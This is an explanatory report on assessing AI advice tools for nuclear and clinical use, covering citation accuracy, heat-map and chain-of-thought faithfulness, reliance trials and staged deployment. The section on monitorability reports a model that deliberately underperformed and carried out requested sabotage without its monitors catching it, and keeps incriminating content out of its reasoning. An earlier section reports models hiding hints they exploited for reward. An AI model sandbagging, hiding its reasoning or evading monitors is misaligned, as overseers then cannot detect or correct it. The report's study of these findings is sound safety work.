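*When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, similarly distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. It notes that citations, as usually displayed, often show only that a source exists, and that checking is an extra task for users who already have a convenient answer.

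### Measured citation accuracy

Most recent measurements concern "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents (2026)* summarises two of these measurements. In a 2025 benchmark of 100 doctoral-level research tasks, the share of citations that supported the associated claim ranged from 78% (OpenAI's Deep Research) to 94% (Claude with search). In a 2026 benchmark of 100 tasks taken from real use of the search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality and 68% for factual accuracy, its weakest areas.

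Even at the highest of these accuracy rates, many answers would contain at least one unsupported claim. If an answer has five cited claims and errors are independent, all five are supported 73% of the time at 94% accuracy and 29% of the time at 78%.

*Cited but Not Verified (2026)* tested 14 language models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider scored lowest on factual accuracy. When the models searched more, their factual accuracy fell, but the links looked as good as before. An owner who checks only that links work could therefore make the assistant worse without noticing.

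The procedure assistant has an easier task because it searches a few hundred controlled documents rather than the whole web, so these percentages don't apply to it directly. They are still a reason for the owner to check, using the plant's own questions, whether the retrieved documents support each claim in the assistant's answers, rather than assume they do because the assistant retrieves them before answering.

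### Heat maps and feature attributions

The weld tool has no passage to cite, so its developers can try to show which parts of the film mattered, usually with a *heat map*, a coloured overlay on the image. The simplest kind measures how much the stated probability changes when each pixel becomes slightly brighter. Another common method, Grad-CAM, uses the network's later layers, which record where in the image the network has detected various patterns. It weights each pattern by its effect on the output and adds the results. In these layers, a typical network reduces an image 224 pixels wide to a grid of 7 by 7 cells, so each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels and the map can't pick out a small pore.

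A *feature attribution* does the same for tools that use a list of measurements. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, divides the output among the inputs using a formula from game theory. Suppose a sepsis model uses only a patient's heart rate and whether a doctor has ordered antibiotics.

| Inputs given to the model | Stated probability of sepsis |
|---|---|
| Neither | 2% |
| High heart rate only | 6% |
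| Antibiotic order only | 10% |
| Both | 30% |

Adding the antibiotic order raises the probability by 8 points if it comes first and by 24 points if it comes after the heart rate. SHAP credits the order with the average, 16 points. Adding the heart rate raises the probability by 4 points if it comes first and by 20 if it comes second, so SHAP credits it with 12. Together they account for the full rise of 28 points.

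This attribution would show that the model relies heavily on antibiotic orders, as Epic's did. But the model can't run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other patients. If antibiotic orders and fast heart rates nearly always occur together, some of the resulting combinations of values hardly ever occur in real patients, and the attribution depends on how the model responds to them. The number of combinations of inputs also doubles with each added input, to about a million for 20 inputs, so the software usually estimates the averages from a sample.

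LIME, another popular method, makes many altered copies of one case, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple formula to them. The explanation describes the formula, which may match the model poorly even on cases similar to that one.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

An explanation can look sensible to an expert and have little to do with the model. For example, lack of fusion appears on a film as a thin dark line. A heat map that only traces sharp edges would highlight that line whether or not the weld tool had used the line.

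*Randomising the model* exposes this fault. The tester replaces the network's learned weights with random numbers and makes the map again. This erases what the network learned about welds, so the new map should look quite different. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed as they should, but guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same pictures after the later layers had been scrambled. Passing the test shows only that the map depends on the model in some way.

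*Removing the features named* is a stricter test. If the highlighted pixels determined the output, deleting them should change it much more than deleting the same number of pixels at random. But a film with holes in it resembles nothing in the training data, so the output may change for that reason alone. Hooker and colleagues addressed this in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) by deleting the pixels from all the images and training a new model on what was left. Several widely used methods were no better than random selection at finding the pixels that mattered.

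The weld tool's owner has already made a claim of this type, about replacing the outlined part of a flagged film with an image of sound weld. The owner should limit the size of the outline, because a tool that outlines half the film will pass the test easily. Testers should also replace an equally large part elsewhere on each film. This should rarely clear the flag, and if it often does, the tool is reacting to the editing.

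*Predicting the output from the explanation* tests whether a person has learned anything about the model. Reviewers see some explanations and then predict what the model will do with a new or altered case. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal compared five methods with this test. Clear improvements were rare. LIME helped with tables of data, and one method based on similar examples helped people predict the effect of changing an input. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations had helped them. An owner therefore can't tell whether heat maps help inspectors predict the model's output by asking whether they find the maps useful.

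### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models now write out steps, called a *chain of thought*, before they give an answer. These steps read like an account of how the model reached its conclusion. Adelard lists as an open research question how far a chain of thought demonstrates the rationale for an output rather than providing only traceability.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested whether a model's chain of thought shows what its answer was based on. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When a hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises the main results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1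 in 39%. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation is not necessarily a candid one. Further training that rewarded correct answers brought only modest improvements, which then levelled off. Models that learned in training to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are publicly available. Each answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six kinds of hint, always pointing to a wrong answer. The table leaves out one kind, which moved the target answer to the first position, because it rarely worked. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 cases, and Young used two methods to decide whether their reasoning acknowledged the hint. In the first, another language model judged whether the reasoning depended on the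 hint. The second searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Acknowledged, according to the single judge | Acknowledged, according to keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in an earlier conversation" | 36% | 69% |
| A Stanford professor favours this answer | 54% | 97% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 70% | 60% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 78% | 81% |
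| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79% | 88% |
| All cases | 70% | 83% |

The two methods differ most on the professor. A keyword search counts any mention of him, even a passing one, while the judge counted only reasoning that relied on him. A "faithfulness rate" is therefore hard to interpret without the scoring rule. The judge's rates also varied between models, from 40% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size.

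DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hint in 75% of influenced answers in Young's study, compared with 39% in Anthropic's. To explain the difference, Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. By either figure, at least a quarter of the influenced answers came with reasoning that did not mention the hint.

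Operators may not see the reasoning. By a rough keyword count, about 88% of the models' reasoning texts mentioned the hint, but only 29% of their final answers did. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the models were told to select one answer, and a short reply to a multiple-choice question has little room for anything else.

With the procedure assistant, the hint comes from an operator instead of a professor, who might type "I think the limit is 65 °C, is that right?" *Unspoken Hints (2025)* found that models often use a plain answer like this without saying so, and are more likely to mention a hint in the form of an equation. The owner can ask each test question with and without a wrong suggestion, and count how often the answer changes. That count matters more than how often the assistant acknowledges the suggestion, because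 an assistant that isn't swayed has nothing to disclose. In Young's experiment, 20% to 45% of hints changed the answer, depending on the model.

### Does leaving out a hint make reasoning unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these experiments confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation runs in many parts of the network at once, so any readable text has to leave most of it out.

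They tested three small models and found, as others had, that at least 80% of the texts counted as unfaithful under the hint test. They then ran other tests on the same texts. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to it. The answer changed in up to 60% of cases, and in more than 20% in many of the experiments. In another test, they altered the model so that it "unlearned" single steps of its reasoning. For one model, at least half of the texts they could test this way contained a step that affected the answer.

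Zaman and Srivastava also let the models try each question many times. With the professor hint, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning him at least once in 16 attempts. With hints hidden in the question's data or formatting, extra attempts made little difference. They claim only that leaving out a hint doesn't prove a chain of thought is unfaithful, not that all chains of thought are faithful.

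The argument about what "unfaithful" should mean is a good one, but it gives an operator little reassurance. A 90% chance over 16 attempts can mean only a 13% chance on each (1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9), and the operator reads one text. If that text omits the suggestion that produced the answer, the operator can't discover the error from it, whether the omission is called unfaithfulness or incompleteness.

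*Thought Branches (2025)* looks directly for what influenced a model's answer by restarting the model from different points in its reasoning and comparing the answers that follow. This can distinguish one bad step from a slight bias that builds up over many sentences. The method is better suited to investigating an incident afterwards than to making decisions in a control room.

### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

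An incomplete chain of thought can still help reveal problematic behaviour. *Monitorability* is the degree to which a person or program can detect such behaviour from the chain of thought, and it can change from one model to the next. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reported that Astra's monitorability was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack quoted the accompanying model card as describing "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability".

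According to OpenAI, Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitors, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes carried out sabotage they had requested without being caught. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text. It stressed that the findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety and security restrictions overall. It concluded that developers need auditing methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

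Astra has a "looped" architecture, which runs internal layers repeatedly so that more of the computation can happen without any text (Fortune, 2026). Several safety experts told Fortune they feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. They said the design didn't necessarily make Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

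None of this measures how well Astra explains a pump procedure. But if an owner's safety case relies on reading the assistant's reasoning, the vendor's next version may weaken that case.

### Explanations as safety evidence

Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, makes the case for using explanations as a routine safety measure. Gigiu is a nurse and independent researcher, and the proposal is not the policy of England's National Health Service (NHS). NHS standards already require a log of hazards and a safety case for health software, but they don't define what evidence about a model's reasoning belongs in them. Gigiu would add it at five points:

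1. When identifying hazards, developers would examine which inputs the model relies on overall.
2. During verification, they would compare explanations of individual cases with clinical expectations.
3. In the clinical evaluation, clinicians would judge whether they can use the explanations.
4. The safety case would bring these findings together.
5. After release, staff would watch for changes in the explanations, which could mean that the model needs retraining.

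Adelard is much more sceptical and doubts that current explanations are correct and understandable. It thinks a model is unlikely to produce explanations that make sense to an operator, because the model's behaviour comes from data and not from an understanding of the plant. Adelard accepts that this may improve as developers begin to design for it. Meanwhile, it recommends working out who needs an explanation and why, since an operator checking one result needs a different explanation from an auditor reviewing a year's decisions.

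The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different users. A developer looking for hazards has time to test what an explanation suggests, while an operator who has to decide within minutes does not. If heat maps repeatedly highlight one workshop's film markers, the developer can cover the markers and see whether the probabilities change. The explanation is useful for prompting that test, even if half the other maps are nonsense.

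Gigiu's second point is the weakest. An explanation may match clinical expectations because the method produces plausible pictures, as the edge-tracing heat maps do. The worked example is a simulated sepsis warning system, so it can't show whether the explanations would have exposed a fault in a real one. Owners who want to use explanations in a safety case should first put them through the faithfulness tests. They would still need measured error rates, since RegLab's participants found that explanations alone are not enough.

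### Interpretable models and physics checks

An owner can avoid the question of faithfulness by choosing a model that people can read. Adelard says decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, are naturally easier to explain. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues for such models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019). She reasons that a perfect explanation of a complex model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputes that readable models are generally less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful measurements.

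No short list of questions about single pixels will find a pore in a radiograph, so the weld tool's developers could divide the task instead. A neural network would locate each mark on the film and measure its length and width, and a short set of written rules would compare those measurements with the acceptance standard. The inspector couldn't see how the network reached its measurements, but could check them by putting a ruler on the film. Dividing the task doesn't help with marks that the network fails to find, so the owner would still have to measure the miss rate.

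A decision tree can also be too large for anyone to review in full. With 20 yes-or-no questions on each path, it can have about a million endings, though an inspector can still follow the path for one weld.

The other alternative is to check the advice without explaining how the tool produced it. Adelard suggests testing whether an output is physically plausible, modelling a proposed design, or trying out a planned sequence of actions on a digital twin (a simulation of the plant). Suppose the procedure assistant tells an operator that a 50 kW heater will warm a tank holding 10 tonnes of water from 20 °C to 60 °C in an hour. Heating a tonne of water by 1 °C takes about 1.16 kWh, so the heater can raise the temperature by at most 4.3 °C an hour, and the job takes more than nine hours. A few lines of conventional code can do this calculation and reject the answer, even if the assistant's reasoning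 is persuasive.

An AI tool can be acceptable even if it fails most of the time, as long as a check can reliably recognise a good answer. In Adelard's example, a system proposes designs, and one good design among many failures is enough if the evaluation can identify it.

Checking advice against physics, however, catches only what is physically impossible. Restarting the pump ten minutes after a trip is possible, and a digital twin will show the damage only if its builders modelled how the motor heats up. For rules that people wrote, such as the 15-minute wait, the independent check has to come from the procedure itself. A program should look up every caution attached to the pump and display it beside the assistant's answer.

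## Testing the tool together with its users

A caution displayed beside an answer prevents damage only if the operator reads it. Tests of accuracy, calibration and citations measure the tool's output, but safety depends on what the operator does after seeing it, which the owner can't predict from the tool's accuracy.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. All the doctors could use the usual reference sources, and a randomly chosen group could also use GPT-4, a language model from 2023. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who didn't have it.

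The gap was even wider for members of the public. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Language models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever sources they liked. Users often left out details that the model needed, and their final answers often omitted correct suggestions the model had made.

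### Over-reliance and under-reliance as rates

The *over-reliance* rate is the share of wrong advice that people accept, and the *under-reliance* rate is the share of right advice that they reject. Suppose a tool answers a yes-or-no question correctly with probability *a*, its users' over-reliance rate is *o*, and their under-reliance rate is *r*. Their decisions are then right with probability

*a*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *a*)(1 − *o*).

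If the tool is right 95% of the time, and its users accept 60% of its wrong answers and reject 1% of its right ones, 96% of their decisions are right. If they reject 10% of the same tool's right answers, 87.5% of their decisions are right.

The weld tool's safety argument already includes rates of over-reliance and under-reliance. The over-reliance rate, *u*, is the share of the tool's missed defects that the inspector also misses. The under-reliance rate, *d*, is the share of correct flags that the inspector dismisses. At the claimed limit, the tool flags 190 of the 200 defective welds each year and misses 10, so each percentage point added to *d* lets another 1.9 defective welds through, while each point added to *u* adds only 0.1. Under-reliance is therefore the bigger danger, and an owner who worries only about excessive trust may overlook it. Inspectors also have a good reason to become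 dismissive, because only 14% of the flags are correct.

The over-reliance rate includes some errors that the advice didn't cause, since an inspector working alone would also miss some of those defects. To estimate how many errors the advice caused, the owner can compare inspectors with and without advice, or record each inspector's answer before and after the advice appears. *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (Stein, 2026) reports that in controlled studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after automated advice in 6% to 11% of cases.

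### A trial for the weld tool

Suppose the owner recruits 32 qualified inspectors and proceeds as follows.

1. Choose the films. Each inspector gets 2,000, of which 20 show defective welds, the plant's usual 1 in 100.
2. Seed the tool's errors. The tool would normally miss one of the 20 defects, but the owner selects the films so that it misses four. These come from the 32 defects that the tool missed in an earlier test on 1,000 defective welds.
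3. Assign the inspectors at random. Sixteen receive the tool's advice and sixteen don't, with separate draws for experienced and less experienced inspectors. Both groups read the same films.
4. Reproduce the working conditions. Inspectors read 80 films a day for 25 days, on the plant's own screens and with the usual interruptions. The owner tells them that the tool can be wrong, but not how often.
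5. Record every verdict, the time it took, any request for a new radiograph, and any change of mind.
6. Have people who don't know which group an inspector was in score the results.

A realistic defect rate matters because people are more likely to miss things that are rare. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching for objects in cluttered images missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. A trial in which half the welds were defective would therefore make inspectors look far more reliable than they are at work.

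The seeded errors should be defects that the tool really missed. If the owner instead attached false low probabilities to clear defects, inspectors would find them more easily than the faint defects the tool misses, and *u* would come out too low.

In *Attitudes towards Trusting Artificial Intelligence Insights*, a pilot study, family doctors gave a diagnosis before and after seeing the AI's answer, which shows exactly who changed their mind. But committing to an answer first may make people harder to sway. If the plant will show the advice together with the film, the main trial should do the same, and a separate group can give a verdict before seeing the advice.

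The trial might produce these results.

| | With advice | Without advice |
|---|---|---|
| Missed by inspectors, among defects the tool misses (64 readings per group) | 40 (62.5%) | 24 (37.5%) |
| Missed by inspectors, among defects the tool flags (256 readings per group) | 3 (1.2%) | 22 (8.6%) |
| Defective welds expected to get past in a year | 8.5 | 20 |

The last row corrects for the seeding by applying the first percentage to 10 welds and the second to 190. Without this correction, the advice would look almost useless, because the inspectors missed 43 defects with it and 46 without it.

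The advice more than halves the defects that get past, but it also makes inspectors worse at finding the ones the tool misses. The result, 8.5 a year, is above the plant's limit of 7 because the owner had assumed that *u* was 50%. It is also very uncertain. With 3 dismissals in 256 readings, the 95% confidence interval for *d* runs from 0.2% to 3.4%, so dismissed flags alone could account for 0.5 to 6.4 welds a year.

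The owner assigned inspectors at random, so the comparison can show that the advice caused the difference, at least for inspectors and films like these. It can't show how the inspectors will behave after two years with the tool, or when nobody is studying them.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial in Pakistan in 2025, compared doctors who received some wrong recommendations with doctors whose recommendations were all correct. Its protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, specifies random assignment and assessors who don't know which group each doctor is in. This design measures the harm from wrong advice, but not whether doctors would do better with no advice.

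### Why rare errors are hard to study

Without seeding, each inspector would come across one missed defect in 25 days. The 16 inspectors with advice would provide only 16 readings for estimating *u*, and the estimate could easily be off by 25 percentage points. The problem is worse for the procedure assistant. If it leaves out an important condition in 1 answer in 1,000, and a crew asks it 20 questions per simulator session, the owner would need about 50 sessions to observe one omission.

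Seeding solves this but can change how people behave. In a 2021 Japanese experiment, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, the AI's list of ten possible diagnoses lacked the right one in 8 of 16 cases. Doctors who notice that a tool is wrong half the time will probably trust it less than they would in practice. Extra misses by the weld tool are less of a problem, because a missed defect produces no alarm and the inspectors don't learn the answers. Extra false alarms, or absurd answers from the procedure assistant, would be obvious.

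Leaving out the tool's errors altogether is worse, because a participant who always agrees with the tool then gets a perfect score. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

### Experiments with wrong advice

The best-known experiment is by Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They showed 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked how likely each of three causes was. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model, and three from a deliberately biased one. Whether the predictions came with image-based explanations was random. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy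 was 73.0%.

| Advice | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 |
| Standard model with explanations | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 |
| Biased model with explanations | −9.1 |

The explanations recovered about 2 points of the loss, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so they may have given no protection. On these figures, advice without explanations improves accuracy overall only if fewer than about 1 case in 5 gets a biased prediction. A good tool would easily meet that condition in normal use, but a weld tool that had learned to recognise workshop markers might not meet it on a new supplier's films.

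Explanations also added little in an experiment with 35 neurosurgeons who read brain scans. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with the AI's predictions. It rose to 88.5% when heat maps were added, but this further increase was not statistically significant.

Experience helps users resist wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested rating. The suggestions were all right for the first 10 mammograms, which built up trust, and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

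| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but no real system produced them. A real system's errors might be easier or harder to spot, so an owner can't assume that experienced inspectors will resist wrong advice 45.5% of the time.

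Good advice can considerably improve users' decisions. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, 50 doctors watched a video of a patient with chest pain and made decisions before and after consulting GPT-4. Stein reports an improvement from 47% to 65% for one version of the patient and from 63% to 80% for the other. The trial randomized which version each doctor saw, but every doctor consulted GPT-4, so some of the gain may have come from thinking about the case again.

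People also defer more when advice is harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. This is a concern for the procedure assistant because an operator can find its omissions only by reading the whole procedure. Most of this evidence comes from written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. People may check less carefully in such cases than they would at work because they face no consequences.

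### An assistant in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, has tested a language-model assistant called AI Consult with real patients. The assistant checks a clinician's notes at set points during a visit, but the clinician makes every decision. Each check produces a green tick, a yellow bell that the clinician may ignore, or a red alert that the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing.

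*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which group they came from. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors, or about one fewer per 18 visits, and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI, whose model the tool uses, funded the study, selected the raters and took part in the analysis. The raters saw only the written record, so a tool that prompts clinicians to write fuller notes could improve the ratings without improving the care.

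Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red alert unresolved. For clinicians without the tool, the software recorded alerts in "shadow mode" without showing them. After a month, clinicians who could see the alerts left only slightly fewer unresolved than those who couldn't. Penda then coached the clinicians who had the tool and showed each one how they compared with colleagues, and their rate of unresolved alerts fell substantially. Penda's staff had also watched clinicians at work and discovered that advice was arriving too slowly to be useful, which earlier testing hadn't revealed.

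In a later trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, and measured whether treatment failed within 14 days. It failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians did not. The clinics contributed very unequal numbers to the two groups, and after adjusting for this, failures were less common with the tool. The adjusted estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to 1 more, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

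The records again looked better with the tool, showing more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. If the trial had measured only the records, the tool would have seemed a clear success. The weld trial is similarly limited because it counts correct verdicts rather than leaks, although a missed defect is much more closely connected to a leak than a poor note is to a failed treatment.

Experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They judged 92% safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4% of cases. Under-reliance was probably the main problem, since the advice was usually good but rarely followed in full, although some clinicians may have known things that the record didn't show. Unlike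 Penda's earlier coaching, the trial offered no extra incentives to use the tool.

The trial recorded only 33 serious adverse events, and none was linked to the tool. Agweyu and colleagues caution that this does not show equal safety and cite a calculation that detecting modest differences in rare events would take more than 100,000 patients.

### Displaying uncertainty

After calibrating a tool, its owner still has to decide how to show its uncertainty. The useful test is whether the display leads people to reject more wrong advice without also rejecting more correct advice.

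Showing people a model's stated probability changes how much they rely on it but doesn't necessarily improve their decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found that people followed a model more when its stated probability was high, yet their decisions were no more accurate overall. Knowing that a model is unsure helps only if the person can do better than the model. An inspector can order a new radiograph, but the people in this experiment had no equivalent option.

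There is some evidence that expressing uncertainty in words helps users. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions using a fictional AI search engine. When the AI's answers began with first-person expressions of doubt, people agreed with it less and gave more correct answers. Over-reliance fell but didn't disappear. Such wording helps only if it appears mainly in wrong answers, and Sadi and colleagues found that the wording of current models' answers gives little indication of whether they are right.

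*Prediction sets* can help users because a short list of possible answers indicates that the model is fairly sure. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024) found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage. Intervals for a measurement, such as 4 to 6 mm, might help in a similar way, but the study didn't include them.

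*Coloured warnings* are easy to notice, but their meaning has to be clear. Penda's red alert indicates how serious the problem is, not how likely the AI is to be right, so a mistaken alert looks just as urgent as a correct one. Penda also found that clinicians began to ignore alerts when the tool gave too many. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial registered for 2026, tests colours that indicate confidence in each recommendation, together with a statement of the model's usual accuracy. The same doctors see both, so the trial can't separate their effects.

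None of these experiments involved nuclear inspectors. The weld tool's owner could add a trial group that sees the flags but not the probabilities.

### Attention and skill over time

A 25-day trial can't reveal habits that take years to form. Stein argues that reliable tools are dangerous because people learn that checking is usually unnecessary, then treat the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong. In cockpit simulations Stein describes, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had previously said they wouldn't do so on such an alert alone.

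Some evidence from medical practice suggests that users can lose skill after an AI tool is introduced. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) examined Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall.

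Some skills appear to fade faster than others. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still control the aircraft by hand mostly well, but they had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position. An inspector's judgement of faint marks is arguably more like these mental tasks than like manual control.

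Users can also learn from a tool. During the Penda study, the share of visits in which the tool's initial check produced a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who used it, which suggests that they had learned to avoid common mistakes. The drop doesn't show how they would have performed if the tool had been taken away. Bye raises the further concern that people who have only ever monitored a system, and never done the work themselves, have no skill to fall back on.

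### Countermeasures proposed for nuclear risk assessment

Stein's proposals are about experts who review safety analyses with AI assistance. There is little direct evidence from this kind of work, so most of the proposals are based on experience in medicine and aviation.

For conclusions that matter to safety, a qualified reviewer would form an initial judgement before seeing the AI's. An experiment in *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) supports the general idea. Designs that made people think before accepting advice reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, but people liked the most effective designs least. Judging first also loses much of the time the AI saves, which is why Stein would not require it everywhere. The weld tool's owner could reserve it for pipes whose failure would be most serious.

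Reviewers would also do some work without AI at regular intervals, to maintain and check their skills. A named person would be responsible for each judgement. Stein cites experiments in which people made fewer errors when they felt personally accountable, while teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that the automation had failed to flag. Requiring a second person to sign off is therefore a weak remedy if both people have read the same AI summary.

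Finally, the organisation would insert errors without warning and measure how many the reviewers catch. For the weld tool, this could mean adding one film with a known defect that the tool missed to each inspector's work every week. Software can reveal the answer as soon as the inspector has given a verdict, so no real weld is at risk. Bye goes further and suggests giving operators good and bad advice in random order to keep them alert, which he calls a "wild idea". That would be hard to defend in a control room during a real disturbance, but it could work in simulator training.

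### Human review as a safeguard

Human review can help because people can use information the tool doesn't have and can refuse advice that makes no sense. Adelard considers human approval of all or key decisions the most realistic arrangement for nuclear uses. Stein adds that slow technical reviews give people chances to catch errors because they have several layers and require written reasons.

However, the person may approve a decision without really checking it. Stein cites the American Patriot missile crews who fired on two friendly aircraft in 2003, killing three people, after the system had classified the aircraft as threats. The crews were trained professionals with formal control over the decision, but their training had not prepared them to verify the classification independently. Adelard also warns that having a person approve each decision may not suit high-volume work. Reading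 20,000 films a year, nearly all of them sound, is high-volume work.

Both arguments are about how often people catch errors, which an owner can measure. A safety case should give human review as much credit as a realistic trial supports. With the trial's figures for *u* and *d*, the weld tool could miss at most 3.8% of defects, instead of 5%, for the plant to stay within its limit of 7.

An owner with no such trial could assume that inspectors find none of the defects the tool misses. If inspectors still dismissed 1% of correct flags, the tool's miss rate would have to be below about 2.5%. To show that, the tool would have to be tested on at least 119 defective welds without a miss, compared with 59 for the original claim. The larger test may well cost less than a month's work by 32 inspectors. But a tool that misses fewer defects usually raises more false alarms, which may lead inspectors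 to dismiss more of the correct flags, so the owner would still have to measure *d*.

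## Staged introduction, monitoring and changes to the tool

The inspector trial lasts 25 days and uses films that the owner selected. The plant will use the weld tool for years, while X-ray sources age, workshops change their methods and developers release new versions. The owner therefore has to keep collecting evidence once the tool is in use, and decide beforehand which results would lead the owner to withdraw it.

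### From shadow running to wider use

The safest way to begin is *shadow running*, in which the tool processes real films but nobody sees its output. The owner can then show the advice to a few inspectors for the least critical pipes. If the results are good, the owner can extend it to everyone. For the weld tool, the plan might look like this.

| Stage | Who sees the advice | Continue if | Stop if |
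|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running, about 7 months | Nobody | The tool misses at most 2 of 124 defective welds and flags at most 6% of sound ones | It misses a third defective weld |
| Limited use, 1 year | Four inspectors, for a quarter of the films | Inspectors wrongly dismiss at most 1 correct flag | They wrongly dismiss a second |
| Wider use | All inspectors | Monitoring and audits stay within their limits | Either one raises an alarm that the owner can't explain |

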